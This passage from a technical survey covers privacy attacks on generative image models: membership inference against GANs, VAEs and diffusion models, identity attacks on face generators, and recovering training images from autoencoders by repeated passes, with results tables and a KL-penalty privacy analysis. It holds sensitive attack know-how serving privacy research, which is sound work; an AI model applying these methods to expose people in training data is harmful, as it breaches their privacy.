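$$\left(\|z\|^2-k\right)^2,$$

where $k$ is the number of coordinates. A code of 512 random numbers from the standard bell curve has a squared length close to 512. Without the penalty, the search can drift to codes that the generator would almost never receive.

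A large distance may also just mean that the search got stuck. One check is to run the search on the generator's own pictures, for which a perfect code exists. Chen and colleagues recovered more than 99% of such pictures from each of four models. In *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019) succeeded on 67% of one face generator's own pictures, and on 96% after ten restarts. They recovered none exactly from a PGGAN trained on bedrooms, so the distance would be worthless as a membership test for that model.

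In *Performing Co-Membership Attacks Against Deep Generative Models*, Liu, Li and Gao (2019) search for the code indirectly, by training a small attacker network $A$ that maps $x$ to a code. Training minimises the distance between $x$ and $G(A(x))$. The network starts from random weights for each new target, so it needs no other data. They tested the attack on GANs and VAEs trained on 800 small greyscale images of either handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothes (Fashion-MNIST). The table gives AUCs, with a range where they tried several search settings.

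| Attack | GAN, digits | VAE, digits | GAN, clothes | VAE, clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest of 2,000 samples | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Direct gradient search | 0.66–0.72 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.52–0.60 | 0.53–0.64 |
| Attacker network | 0.74–0.76 | 0.79–1.00 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.99–1.00 |

Oddly, direct search did worse against the digit VAE than simply comparing $x$ with 2,000 samples. Direct search probably isn't that weak in general, since Chen and colleagues later used a version of it very successfully against a VAE trained on faces.

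Liu and colleagues also introduced the co-membership attack, for an attacker who has several records, such as the photographs on one person's phone, and knows that either all or none of them were in the training set. A single attacker network finds codes for all the records, and the attacker uses the average distance to judge membership. Against the digit GAN, the AUC rose to between 0.82 and 0.85 with two records and to 1.00 with eight. With eight pictures of clothes, it reached 0.80 after a longer search. Liu and colleagues argue that direct search cannot achieve this gain because it shares no information between records. But an attacker could search for each record separately and then average the distances, and some of the gain presumably comes from averaging alone.

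### Counting the samples that fall near a record

Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, need only samples. Their Monte Carlo attack draws $n$ samples $g_1,\dots,g_n$ and computes the share that fall within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the record:

$$\hat f(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\left[d(g_i,x)\le\varepsilon\right].$$

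A higher share suggests that the record was in the training data. The experiments usually used a million samples, and the best distance $d$ was computed after reducing each picture to 40 numbers that describe the main ways pictures in the dataset differ.

The choice of $\varepsilon$ matters a lot. The best rule they found was to measure the distance from each candidate record to its nearest sample and set $\varepsilon$ to the median of those distances, so that exactly half of the candidates have at least one sample within range. The attacker knows that half of the candidates are members and flags that many, so the attack flags the half whose nearest samples are closest, and the number of samples within range no longer matters. With this rule, the attack is the same as Chen and colleagues' comparison with released samples, except for the measure of distance.

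Hilprecht and colleagues trained models on 6,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training digits. They mixed 100 of those 6,000 digits (members) with 100 digits the models hadn't seen, and flagged the 100 most likely to be members. When they attacked a VAE, 60% of the flagged digits were members, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

They also imagined a regulator who suspects a company trained a model on a particular dataset without permission. The regulator has two sets of 100 records, knows that only one set came from the training data, and picks the set that contributes more of the 100 flagged records. This worked almost every time against the VAE and 75% of the time against a GAN. If the true set contributes about 60 of the flagged records on average, it will rarely contribute fewer than 50. Each attack took about seven minutes on a rented computer that cost $0.90 an hour.

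A leak that is useless against one person can therefore be good evidence about a whole dataset. However, the attack needs a model that generates good images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs of objects, Hilprecht and colleagues' models produced only blurs, and the single-record attack was right 51% of the time against the GAN. The attack on the same GAN's discriminator was right 98% of the time, so the discriminator had memorized photographs that left hardly any trace in the generator's samples.

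### Calibrating for easy pictures

A plain face in front of a plain wall is easy for any face generator to reproduce, while a face half hidden by a hat and a hand is hard. The raw distance therefore depends on the picture as well as on membership. Chen and colleagues correct for this with a second generator, the reference model, trained on similar pictures that do not include $x$. They search both models and subtract:

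$$d_{\text{cal}}(x)=d_{\text{target}}(x)-d_{\text{reference}}(x).$$

Four photographs with made-up distances show the effect.

| Photograph | Target model | Reference model | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain face, member | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Plain face, non-member | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Face with hat and hand, member | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Face with hat and hand, non-member | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

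An attacker who flags the two smallest raw distances picks both plain faces and misses the member with the hat. One of the plain faces is a non-member, which the target model reproduces well only because any model would. After calibration, both members have negative scores and both non-members score just above zero, so a threshold of −0.02 separates them.

This is the same idea as the zlib score for GPT-2, which also picked out records that a model handles unexpectedly well. Chen and colleagues derive the idea from a Bayesian argument, in which an attacker would ideally compare the target model with the average of all the models that training without $x$ might have produced. They show that one reference model is a fair substitute if those models are very similar.

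Calibration helped most when the attacker had the model's weights. Against a PGGAN trained on 20,000 CelebA faces, it raised that attacker's AUC from 0.59 to 0.68. The AUC rose only from 0.57 to 0.58 for an attacker who could only query the model, and from 0.53 to 0.54 for one who had only samples. In these last two cases, the attacker didn't know the target's design and used one PGGAN, trained on a different collection of faces, as the reference for every target.

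### Larger training sets leak less

Chen and colleagues varied the number of faces on which they trained the PGGAN. Without calibration, the AUCs were as follows.

| Training photographs | Released samples only | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1,024 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2,048 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 4,096 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 20,000 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

A GAN trained on the 280 photographs of the running example would be very vulnerable to the attack, but with 20,000 photographs the attack is barely better than chance. Attacks in the other experiments also weakened as the training set grew. The AUC of Liu and colleagues' attack on GANs trained on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.72 with 800 training pictures to 0.57 with more than 3,000. When Hilprecht and colleagues trained their VAE on 24,000 digits instead of 6,000, the accuracy of the Monte Carlo attack on single records dropped from 60%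 to 51%, and the regulator's accuracy dropped from nearly 100% to 58%.

The decline is less reassuring for hospitals, which often have only a few thousand records. Chen and colleagues also attacked a GAN trained on intensive-care records, each a list of 1,071 yes-or-no entries. Using the model's weights and calibration, the attack reached an AUC of 0.85 when the GAN was trained on 2,048 patients and still reached 0.75 when it was trained on 4,096.

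A GAN's vulnerability depends on which records it was trained on as well as how many. Liu and colleagues trained one GAN on the pictures that an earlier GAN had reproduced least accurately, and another on the same number of random pictures. The first produced more varied samples but was easier to attack, so unusual records may be at greater risk than the averages suggest.

The AUC also depends on how researchers choose the members. When Chen and colleagues picked 20,000 CelebA photographs at random, the uncalibrated attack with access to the weights had an AUC of 0.54. When they instead picked people and included every photograph of each, the AUC was 0.59. In the second case, an attack can succeed by recognising a person without recognising the particular photograph.

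These papers mostly report AUCs or overall accuracy, not true-positive rates at low false-positive rates. Liu and colleagues do report identifying about 80% of members with no false positives when the training set had hundreds of digits. But they tested only a few dozen pictures, too few to measure a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Why VAEs leaked more than GANs

All three papers found VAEs easier to attack than GANs. Against models trained on 20,000 faces, Chen and colleagues' calibrated attack with access to the weights had an AUC of 0.94 for a VAE and between 0.55 and 0.68 for three GANs.

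The most likely reason is that a VAE's training objective includes a reconstruction term, which directly reduces the distance that the attacker measures. A GAN has no such term, and its generator may never learn to produce some of the training photographs. Chen and colleagues also tested a hybrid that adds a VAE's reconstruction objective to a GAN. The attack's AUC against the hybrid was 0.76, higher than against any of the pure GANs, although the hybrid's pictures were the worst of the four.

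A VAE also has an encoder. If the owner releases it, an attacker can find a record's latent code in one pass instead of searching for it. Hilprecht and colleagues' reconstruction attack encodes $x$, decodes it many times with fresh noise, and averages the reconstruction error. It identified single members with 70% accuracy on digits, 57% on clothes and 99% on CIFAR-10, where the Monte Carlo attack had nearly failed. Its accuracy also fell less than the Monte Carlo attack's as the training set grew, and was 57% with 24,000 digits. Switching off half of the VAE's neurons at random during training reduced the attack's accuracy on digits from 70% to 54%, but made the generated digits blurrier.

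In 2019, Webster and colleagues measured how much worse generative models reproduce held-out faces than training faces. One of their models, GLO, has no discriminator and learns to rebuild each training picture from a fixed random code assigned to it. When GLO was trained on 128 faces, its median error was 97% lower on training faces than on held-out ones. The gap fell to 18% with 8,192 training faces and 4% with 26,000. A PGGAN trained on 26,000 faces had a gap of 2%. Neither gap at 26,000 faces was statistically significant.

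Webster and colleagues could not train a good GAN on the smaller datasets, so their results don't show that a GAN would have leaked less on them. They also used raw distances, so their finding of no detectable overfitting in GANs may partly reflect a weak test. Chen and colleagues' calibrated attack did find some leakage from a PGGAN trained on 20,000 faces. FID was an even weaker test and missed even the memorisation in the small GLO models.

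### Attacks that start with less than the whole record

All of these attacks require the attacker to already have $x$. Unlike the scores Carlini and colleagues used for GPT-2, the raw distance also cannot identify which of the generator's own samples are copies of training data. Every picture the generator makes has a code that reproduces it perfectly, so its distance is zero whether or not it copies a training photograph.

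Repeats among the samples are more informative. Liu and colleagues describe a test that Arora, Risteski and Zhang proposed in 2018, based on the birthday paradox. If a generator had memorised 280 photographs and output one at random each time, 20 samples would include a repeat about half the time. The attacker needs no photograph for this test, but a repeat could also be a face that the generator produces often and that isn't in the training data.

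A search can also start from part of a record. Webster and colleagues (2019) hid part of a face, searched for the code whose output best matched the visible part, and looked at what the generator produced in the gap. If a model had memorised the photograph, this could reveal the hidden part. The PGGAN generated a plausible face in the right pose, but it was a different person, even when the photograph came from the training set. They showed only a few examples of this. In a separate test on eyes and mouths alone, they found no significant difference between training and held-out faces.

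A GAN trained on photographs of towers produced recognisable images of the Eiffel Tower. A model can evidently reveal what was in its training photographs without reproducing any of them, and it may reveal who was in them in the same way.

Webster, Rabin and colleagues tested this on faces two years later, in *This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces* (2021). They assumed an attacker who has a list of people and some photographs of each, but none of the training photographs. The attacker trains a face recogniser on that list, generates about twice as many faces as there are people on it, and uses the recogniser to match each generated face to a person. Anyone matched far more often than average was probably in the training set.

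The researchers had a list of 8,631 people from the VGGFace2 dataset. They trained a StyleGAN on 40,000 photographs of 111 of those people, then flagged everyone on the list whose name came up at least ten times as often as the average. This picked out 59 people, 41 of whom had been in the training set. Random guessing would have been right about once in 78 tries.

| People in the training set | Training photographs | People flagged | Correctly flagged |
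|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 40,000 | 59 | 41 |
| 220 | 80,000 | 49 | 37 |
| 440 | 160,000 | 28 | 12 |
| 880 | 320,000 | 21 | 3 |

With 880 people in the training set, the attack was hardly better than guessing. But adding people does not protect someone who appears much more often than the others. Webster and colleagues trained another StyleGAN on 300 photographs each of 80 people and 20 photographs each of 2,000 others. The attack flagged 32 people, 18 of whom were among the 80. Training for longer also raised the attack's precision after the generated pictures had stopped improving, which is a reason to stop training early.

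This attack comes closer to inversion than the earlier ones because the generated faces show what a training subject looks like. Some of the faces Webster and colleagues print strongly resemble the person in the training photographs, though with a different pose or expression. In the terms used for classifiers, such a face is a likeness rather than an extracted record. The attacker still needs a list of candidates with photographs of each, and cannot identify anyone who isn't on it.

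### The same attacks on diffusion models

*Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?* (Duan, Kong and colleagues, 2023) tests the older attacks on a diffusion model trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, with another 25,000 as non-members. The Monte Carlo attack was right 50.5% of the time, and Chen and colleagues' comparison with released samples was right 50.7% of the time. A gradient search took too much computation because it would have to work backwards through every denoising step. Duan and colleagues therefore used codes found by another method to estimate the best accuracy such a search could reach, and got 61.5%. Their own attack, which measures errors at individual denoising steps, reached 81%, or 89% with an added neural network.

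One of their explanations is that diffusion models generalise better. The model's samples were almost as close to the held-out pictures (an FID of 9.85) as to the training pictures (9.66). But they also point out that earlier studies used much smaller training sets. Chen and colleagues' sample comparison had already fallen to an AUC of 0.51 against a GAN trained on 20,000 faces, so the number of pictures may explain its failure here as much as the type of model does. A better attack on the same model succeeded, so this failure doesn't show that the model was safe.

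More recent work has largely moved from GANs and VAEs to diffusion models. Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models*, cite Duan and colleagues' result and leave the GAN and VAE attacks out of their comparison. The network in a diffusion model takes a picture as input rather than a latent code, so Rao and colleagues skip the search. They give it $x$ and measure how much noise it predicts, which tends to be less for training pictures. On a model trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, this single query had an AUC of 0.90 and identified 36% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The attacker needs access to the noise prediction, which a service that returns only finished pictures does not provide. Rao and colleagues describe membership inference as a precursor to model inversion that leaves out the hard part, finding the training pictures.

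## Recovering training images by running an autoencoder repeatedly

Training images can be easy to recover from an autoencoder. It takes an image and returns an image, so its output can go back in as the next input. With some autoencoders, repeating this enough times from random noise produces a training image.

*Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues, 2019, based on work from 2018) first described the effect. *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler, 2020) then showed it on a larger scale. Both papers use plain autoencoders, trained only to minimize the squared difference between a picture and its reconstruction, with no discriminator or KL penalty.

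### Fixed points, attractors and basins

Let $f(x)=\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x))$ be one pass through the encoder and decoder. An image $x^*$ is a fixed point if $f(x^*)=x^*$. If an autoencoder reproduces its training images perfectly, they are all fixed points, but this alone doesn't help an attacker recover them. The identity function also reproduces every training image perfectly, but applying it repeatedly to noise leaves the noise unchanged.

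The attack works only if the training image is an attractor, a fixed point that repeated passes through the autoencoder converge to from every starting point close enough to it. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting points that converge to it.

Suppose a picture is a single number and the training picture is 3. Close to 3, the autoencoder behaves like

$$f(x)\approx 3+s\,(x-3),$$

where $s$ is the slope of $f$ at 3. An attacker who starts at 3.8 has an error of 0.8. With a slope of 0.5, the error shrinks to 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1. With a slope of 1.2, it grows to 0.96, then 1.15, then 1.38, and the attacker moves away from the training picture even though $f(3)=3$ still holds.

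Now suppose there is a second training picture, 7, and the slope is 0.5 at both. The output is smaller than the input just above 3 and larger than the input just below 7, so the output must equal the input somewhere in between. If this happens only once, say at 5, then 5 is also a fixed point, but repeated passes move nearby inputs away from it. Inputs between 3 and 5 end at 3, and inputs between 5 and 7 end at 7, so 5 is the border between the two basins.

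A picture has thousands of numbers, so the slope is replaced by the Jacobian, a square table of how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which one pass stretches or shrinks small errors in particular directions. A fixed point is an attractor if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian there is below 1 in absolute value, and is not an attractor if any eigenvalue is above 1 in absolute value.

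Radhakrishnan and colleagues argue informally that if each eigenvalue had an even chance of being small enough, the chance that all of them were would be $1/2^d$ for a picture with $d$ numbers. This estimate is too low for their main network. A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, but the network's layers are only 1,024 units wide, so at most 1,024 eigenvalues can differ from zero, and the rest are already small enough. Even so, attractors would be very unlikely by chance, so something in training must favour them.

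They proved that it does in a simple case, a network with one hidden layer and one training picture. The largest eigenvalue at that picture is

$$\lambda=\frac{\phi'(v)\,v}{\phi(v)},$$

where $\phi$ is the function that each hidden unit applies to its input and $v$ is a weight that training determines. In their example, with two hidden units and the common sigmoid function, training ends at $v\approx0.929$, which gives $\lambda\approx0.263$. Each pass therefore removes about three quarters of a small error. They also showed that infinitely many other weights would reproduce the picture exactly without making it an attractor, so a perfect fit is not enough. The proof has a serious limitation, though. It assumes starting weights built from the training picture itself, and ordinary training starts from random ones. For very wide sigmoid networks, Jiang and Pehlevan (2020), in *Associative Memory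 in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders*, showed that several training examples can be attractors at once under certain conditions.

### Five hundred photographs and a cartoon

In the main 2020 experiment, the researchers trained a ten-layer autoencoder on 500 pictures, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They computed the eigenvalues at each picture and found that all 500 were attractors.

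They then damaged the training pictures with random noise or coloured squares and ran the network on them repeatedly until the output stopped changing. The network usually returned the original, and far more often than chance even when half of the picture was corrupted. When it failed, it could settle on a similar-looking training picture. It succeeded about as often as a program that searches the training set for the nearest picture, so it was behaving much like a stored copy of the dataset.

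An attacker may not have a damaged training picture, so the tests that started from unrelated images matter more. Radhakrishnan and colleagues started from 40,000 ImageNet pictures that the network had never seen and from 20,000 images of noise. They found no spurious attractors (attractors that are not training pictures). For this network, an attacker could therefore start from noise and trust that the resulting image was a training picture. The attacker might still not recover all 500 pictures, since some basins may be so small that random starts rarely land in them.

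Recovery is less reliable with other networks. The researchers found spurious attractors in autoencoders trained on 100 black-and-white pictures from CIFAR-10. An attacker who does not know the training set has no simple way to tell these attractors from training images. With one network shape and 100 such pictures, the number stored as attractors ranged from 2 to 100, depending on the training algorithm and the activation function in the hidden units.

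Larger networks stored more training images, even though they have more ways to fit the same images without contracting towards them. A network with 512 units per layer, trained on 100 handwritten digits, stored none of them with one hidden layer, 24 with 11 hidden layers and 99 with 31. In the 2019 paper, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a 14-layer network on 20 digits, and it turned arbitrary images into one of those digits in a single pass.

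The researchers also trained a sequence encoder, which maps each image to the next one rather than to itself as an autoencoder does. They used 389 frames of the Disney cartoon *Steamboat Willie*, with the last frame mapped back to the first. Repeated passes through the network, starting from random noise, produced the whole sequence. The attractor is the entire loop of frames, so no single frame is a fixed point.

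Loops were easier to store than separate pictures. A network with a single hidden layer, which had stored none of the 100 digits as an autoencoder, stored all of them as one repeating sequence. In one dimension, this is because the slopes around a loop multiply. One step can stretch an error by 1.2 if another halves it, since together they reduce the error to 0.6 of its original size. A separate picture has only one step, so that step must shrink the error.

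### Small training sets and a nearly perfect fit

In these experiments, the researchers trained each autoencoder on at most 2,000 pictures, normally until the mean squared error fell below $10^{-8}$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical error is then 0.0001 per pixel, about 40 times smaller than the smallest step in brightness an ordinary image file can record. Few people would train an autoencoder that long for practical use. The running example's 280 face photographs would be few enough for this attack, but an owner who stopped training earlier might be safe from it.

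Testing how well an autoencoder reconstructs new images would not reveal that its training images can be recovered. One network, trained on 2,000 images of digits, reconstructed 58,000 unseen digits well in one pass, but further passes turned them into training digits.

Abitbul and Dar (2023), in *How Much Training Data is Memorized in Overparameterized Autoencoders?*, considered these conditions restrictive and built a stronger attack. Their attacker has a training image with many pixels erased but does not know which ones. In each round, the attacker runs the current guess through the autoencoder, moves the pixels that seem intact back towards their values in the damaged copy, and updates the estimate of which pixels are missing. The attacker treats a pixel as erased if the reconstruction makes it more than twice as bright as it is in the damaged copy.

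On an autoencoder trained on 50 photographs of house numbers to the usual mean squared error of $10^{-8}$, this method recovered 78% of the pictures almost exactly for one pattern of erased pixels, while plain repetition recovered 4%. The method also worked with larger training sets and a much looser fit, with an error of $10^{-4}$. The table gives the share of pictures recovered with a typical error of about 2% of the brightness range or less, over three patterns of erased pixels.

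| Training set | Plain repetition | New attack | New attack, erased pixels known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 small ImageNet pictures | 1–8% | 45–57% | 76–84% |
| 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures | 1–10% | 23–76% | 29–86% |

A good method for filling gaps might restore any picture, so Abitbul and Dar also ran the attack on pictures from outside the training set. It recovered none of them almost exactly, and at best only two of 600 approximately. Most work on attractors lacks this control, and the result makes a strong case that the missing pixels came from memorised training images. But they ran the control on the most closely fitted models, so general knowledge of what pictures look like may explain part of the attack's success on the models in the table.

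The attacker also has to start with part of the record. In a similar test, Webster and colleagues hid part of a face and had a GAN fill the gap, but the completed face was a different person's. The autoencoders here returned the right picture, although the two results are only loosely comparable because the GAN had a larger training set and a different training objective.

### How far a plain autoencoder is a generative model

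Unlike a VAE, a plain autoencoder has no fixed distribution from which to draw new codes, so its decoder may turn a random code into a meaningless image. Under a strict definition, a plain autoencoder is therefore not a generative model, and recovering images from one does not contradict Sun and colleagues' statement about generative models.

The distinction is not sharp, however, because starting from noise and repeating the pass until a picture appears is itself a way of generating pictures. Alain and Bengio had earlier shown that, in an autoencoder trained to remove a little noise, the difference $f(x)-x$ points towards regions where the data are denser. Diffusion models rely on the same idea. Used this way, the network with 500 attractors is a very poor generator because, as far as anyone could find, it can produce only its training pictures, which also makes it very vulnerable to model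 inversion.

Autoencoders also matter here in practice because latent diffusion models contain one. That autoencoder has to handle almost any picture, so the results for 500 pictures may not apply to it.

The attack requires access to both the encoder and decoder, or to an interface that accepts an image and returns its reconstruction. If the owner releases only the decoder, as one might for a generative service, an attacker cannot feed its output back in. An attacker with access to the reconstruction interface can run the autoencoder repeatedly without the weights, and needs them only to check the eigenvalues.

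### The same loop in latent space

Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, which they revised in 2026, start the loop from a latent code instead of a picture. They decode the code, encode the result, and repeat:

$$z_{t+1}=\mathrm{enc}(\mathrm{dec}(z_t)).$$

At every code $z$, the difference $\mathrm{enc}(\mathrm{dec}(z))-z$ is an arrow that shows where the next pass will move the code. Fumero and colleagues call these arrows the latent vector field. If a code is a fixed point of this loop, the picture it decodes to is a fixed point of the original loop, so the fixed points of the two loops correspond. Codes are easier to work with because they are shorter than pictures, and if they have only two numbers, one can draw the arrows on paper.

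They argue that most autoencoders have attractors, not just those that fit a small training set perfectly, because common training methods push a network towards contraction: weight decay (which penalises large weights), adding noise to the inputs, the KL penalty of a VAE and a narrow bottleneck (a short latent code). Under idealised assumptions, they also prove that the arrows point towards denser regions of latent space, so that the attractors are local peaks of the distribution of codes. A peak could be a single memorised record or a typical example of a large group.

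To see which it is, they trained 30 autoencoders on CIFAR, handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, with codes of between 2 and 512 numbers. They started from training pictures and repeated the loop until the code stopped moving or 3,000 passes had gone by. They then decoded each attractor and computed its cosine similarity to the closest training picture. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two lists of numbers, and it is 1 if one list is a multiple of the other. The average over all attractors is their memorisation coefficient. (The printed formula takes the minimum over the training set, but the description in words requires the maximum.)

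The autoencoders with the tightest bottlenecks, with codes of 2 to 16 numbers, produced the attractors most like training pictures and had the largest errors on new pictures. As the codes got longer, these errors fell and the decoded attractors looked less like training pictures, eventually resembling patterns and textures.

### A close likeness without a stored record

Fumero and colleagues explain that this has a different cause from the earlier, seemingly opposite result, in which bigger networks memorised more. The networks of Radhakrishnan and colleagues overfitted. They had enough capacity to reproduce every training picture almost perfectly, and they contracted towards each one separately. An autoencoder with a code of two numbers is over-regularised, meaning it is too restricted to fit even its training data well. Its Jacobian can have at most two non-zero eigenvalues, so one pass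 removes small changes to a picture in nearly every direction and is likely to erase an unusual pen stroke in a digit.

Repeated passes through the autoencoder probably leave something like a typical 1 or a typical trouser leg. Such an attractor will be close to some training picture, because a training set of thousands of digits contains many typical ones. It would probably be close to some held-out digit too, but the memorisation coefficient measures closeness only to training pictures.

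Cosine similarity is also a lenient measure. On a scale where pixel values are never negative, if half of a picture's pixels have a brightness of 0.4 and the other half 0.6, a blank grey image has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to it, whatever the picture shows. By contrast, Radhakrishnan and colleagues counted a picture as recovered only if the total distance to the original was below $10^{-7}$.

A high coefficient need not mean that a network has stored training images. The clearest evidence comes from Fumero and colleagues' own experiment, which followed one autoencoder with codes of 128 numbers as it trained on handwritten digits. At the start, every code they tried ended at a single attractor, so the network could hold at most one training image in this way, yet the coefficient was high. As the network improved, the number of attractors grew and the coefficient fell.

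Even untrained networks can have attractors. *Randomly initialized autoencoders* (2026) studies how the choice of random starting weights determines whether an autoencoder has stable fixed points before training. An attractor is therefore not evidence about a training record until someone compares the two.

With a tight bottleneck, an attractor that closely resembles a training image is therefore more like a general picture of its class than a recovered record. Evidence of recovery would require showing that attractors match training images better than held-out ones, or that an attractor disappears when its image is left out of training. The experiment also started from the training images, which an attacker would not have.

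Overfitting can raise the same coefficient. When Fumero and colleagues kept the code at 128 numbers and trained on fewer pictures, the attractors again became more like training pictures, which fits the earlier experiments. The reconstruction error on the training set can help distinguish the two causes, which the coefficient cannot do, because the error is close to zero in a network that has overfitted this strongly and large in one whose bottleneck is too tight.

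### Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, starting from noise

Fumero and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which is publicly available. They drew 4,096 random codes and ran the loop on each up to 500 times. This experiment used no training images as input, so it is closer to a real attack than the bottleneck experiment.

The resulting attractors decode to geometric patterns and textures, with no recognisable scenes or people. The researchers used them as a dictionary, a set of building blocks for assembling other pictures, and did not present them as training pictures. They encoded 500 pictures from each of six datasets, including satellite images and microscope images of tissue, and approximated each picture's code as a weighted sum of a few attractors, which a standard algorithm chose one at a time. The attractors gave a smaller error than the same number of random directions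 in latent space.

Fumero and colleagues describe this as recovering information from the network's weights without any input data, which is true of the attractors but not of the pictures. To reconstruct a picture, the algorithm needs that picture's own code to choose the building blocks and how much of each to use, so an attacker would already need to have the picture. The result does show that the attractors reflect the general structure of images more than random directions do. Because the building blocks also work for satellite and tissue images, they are more likely to capture edges and textures than to capture particular photographs.

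Ordinary pictures are not attractors of this autoencoder either. In *Déjà-VAE*, Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues (2026) passed 179 pictures repeatedly through the version in Stable Diffusion 1.5, saving the result as a normal image file after each pass. The typical error grew about fourfold between the 5th and 25th passes. They were studying why pictures degrade after many rounds of editing and did not look for training pictures, so a few heavily memorised ones could still behave differently.

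A membership test that checks how little a picture changes in a single pass could flag generated pictures that were never in the training set. An unrelated paper with almost the same name, *Déjà VAE* (2026), suggests this problem. It treats a small movement in a picture's features after one pass through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder as a sign that an AI model generated the picture. A decoder leaves traces in everything it produces, and these bring its output closer to a fixed point. A similar caution applies to diffusion models. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* (2026) reports that repeated noising and denoising can settle on faces that have lost most of their detail and match no training picture.

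## What the KL penalty in a variational autoencoder protects

Radhakrishnan and colleagues recovered training images from autoencoders that had no KL penalty. In a VAE, this penalty limits how much information a latent code can carry about its record. Raising the penalty's coefficient, β, therefore gives codes some privacy protection, because someone who obtains the code of a photograph learns less from it. But the model's weights can also retain training records, even if no code leaks, and the penalty does not limit how much they retain.

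### How much a code can carry

The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much, on average, a code $Z$ reveals about its record $X$. It is zero if codes have nothing to do with records. To relate it to the KL penalty, let $q(z)$ be the distribution of codes when one pools the codes of all records. For any record and any code,

$$\log\frac{q_\phi(z|x)}{p(z)}=\log\frac{q_\phi(z|x)}{q(z)}+\log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}.$$

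Averaging over all records and their codes gives

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\right]=I(X;Z)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

The left side is the average KL penalty. The last term measures how much the distribution of the pooled codes differs from the bell curve. It can't be negative, so the average penalty is at least as large as the mutual information. This decomposition comes from Hoffman and Johnson's *ELBO Surgery* (2016).

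Suppose the encoder gives a photograph a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in one coordinate. The penalty for that coordinate is

$$\tfrac12\left(1+0.25-1-\log 0.25\right)\approx0.82\text{ nats}.$$

A nat is about 1.44 bits, so this penalty is 1.18 bits. If every photograph has the same penalty in each of 32 coordinates, the codes can carry up to 38 bits on average. Singling out one of 60,000 records takes only about 16 bits, and one person among everyone alive about 33. A penalty of this size therefore does not rule out that a code identifies its record.

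A KL of 38 bits does not show that a code identifies its record either, because it is only an upper bound on the information the code carries about the record. Suppose the encoder gives every photograph a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate. The KL is still 1.18 bits per coordinate, but all photographs have the same distribution of codes, so a code carries no information about which photograph produced it. If instead half of the photographs have a mean of 1 in a coordinate and the other half have a mean of −1, the KL is the same, but the coordinate carries about 0.91 bits because the two bell curves barely overlap.

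If all the records come from a training set of $N$ records, a code also cannot carry more than $\log N$ of information about which record it belongs to. Hoffman and Johnson expect the information to come close to this maximum when reconstructions are very precise. For 60,000 records the maximum is 16 bits, so at least 22 of the 38 bits in the example would be slack. For the 280 face photographs it is 8.1 bits, which is enough to pick a photograph from a list the attacker already has. Without the list, the attacker needs a code that describes the face or a decoder that has memorised it.

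*Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* (2019) reduces the slack by replacing the encoder's Gaussian noise with echo noise, for which the mutual information has an exact formula.

### When the ceiling is low enough to help

A low ceiling does give some protection. Alsulaimawi and Liu (2026), in *Distributed Deep Variational Approach for Privacy-preserving Data Release*, use a classical result, Fano's inequality, to turn mutual information into a limit on an attacker's success. For an attacker who tries to tell which of $N$ equally likely possibilities a code belongs to,

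$$P(\text{error})\ge\frac{\log_2N-I-1}{\log_2N},$$

with $I$ in bits. If the average penalty over 60,000 records is 5 bits, $I$ is at most 5 and the attacker must be wrong at least 62% of the time. With a penalty of 38 bits, the inequality guarantees nothing.

The bound also guarantees nothing about a yes-or-no attribute, as Alsulaimawi and Liu point out. With $N=2$, the numerator is zero or negative however small $I$ is. A diagnosis can be a single bit, which a code with a 5-bit allowance can easily hold.

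The ceiling is also an average over records. If 279 photographs use 10 bits each and one unusual photograph uses 300, the average is only about 11 bits, and the person in the unusual photograph has much less protection than the average suggests.

A more practical problem is that the ceiling applies only to the noisy code $z$. Software often uses the mean $\mu$ as a record's code because it is more stable, and $\mu$ contains no noise. If two photographs have means of 1.00 and 1.01 in some coordinate and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, it is almost impossible to tell them apart by their noisy codes but easy to do so by their means. Sending several noisy codes of the same photograph also weakens the protection, because an attacker can average them, and averaging four codes halves the noise.

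### Turning β up

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, supply a lower limit on the information to go with the upper one:

$$H-D\le I(X;Z)\le R.$$

The rate $R$ is the average KL penalty, and the distortion $D$ is the average reconstruction error, measured as $-\log p_\theta(x|z)$. $H$ is the fixed entropy of the data. As reconstructions improve, $D$ falls and the left side rises, so codes that support accurate reconstruction must be informative. This makes precise the objection to Sun and colleagues' remark that a VAE's codes are too random to breach anyone's privacy.

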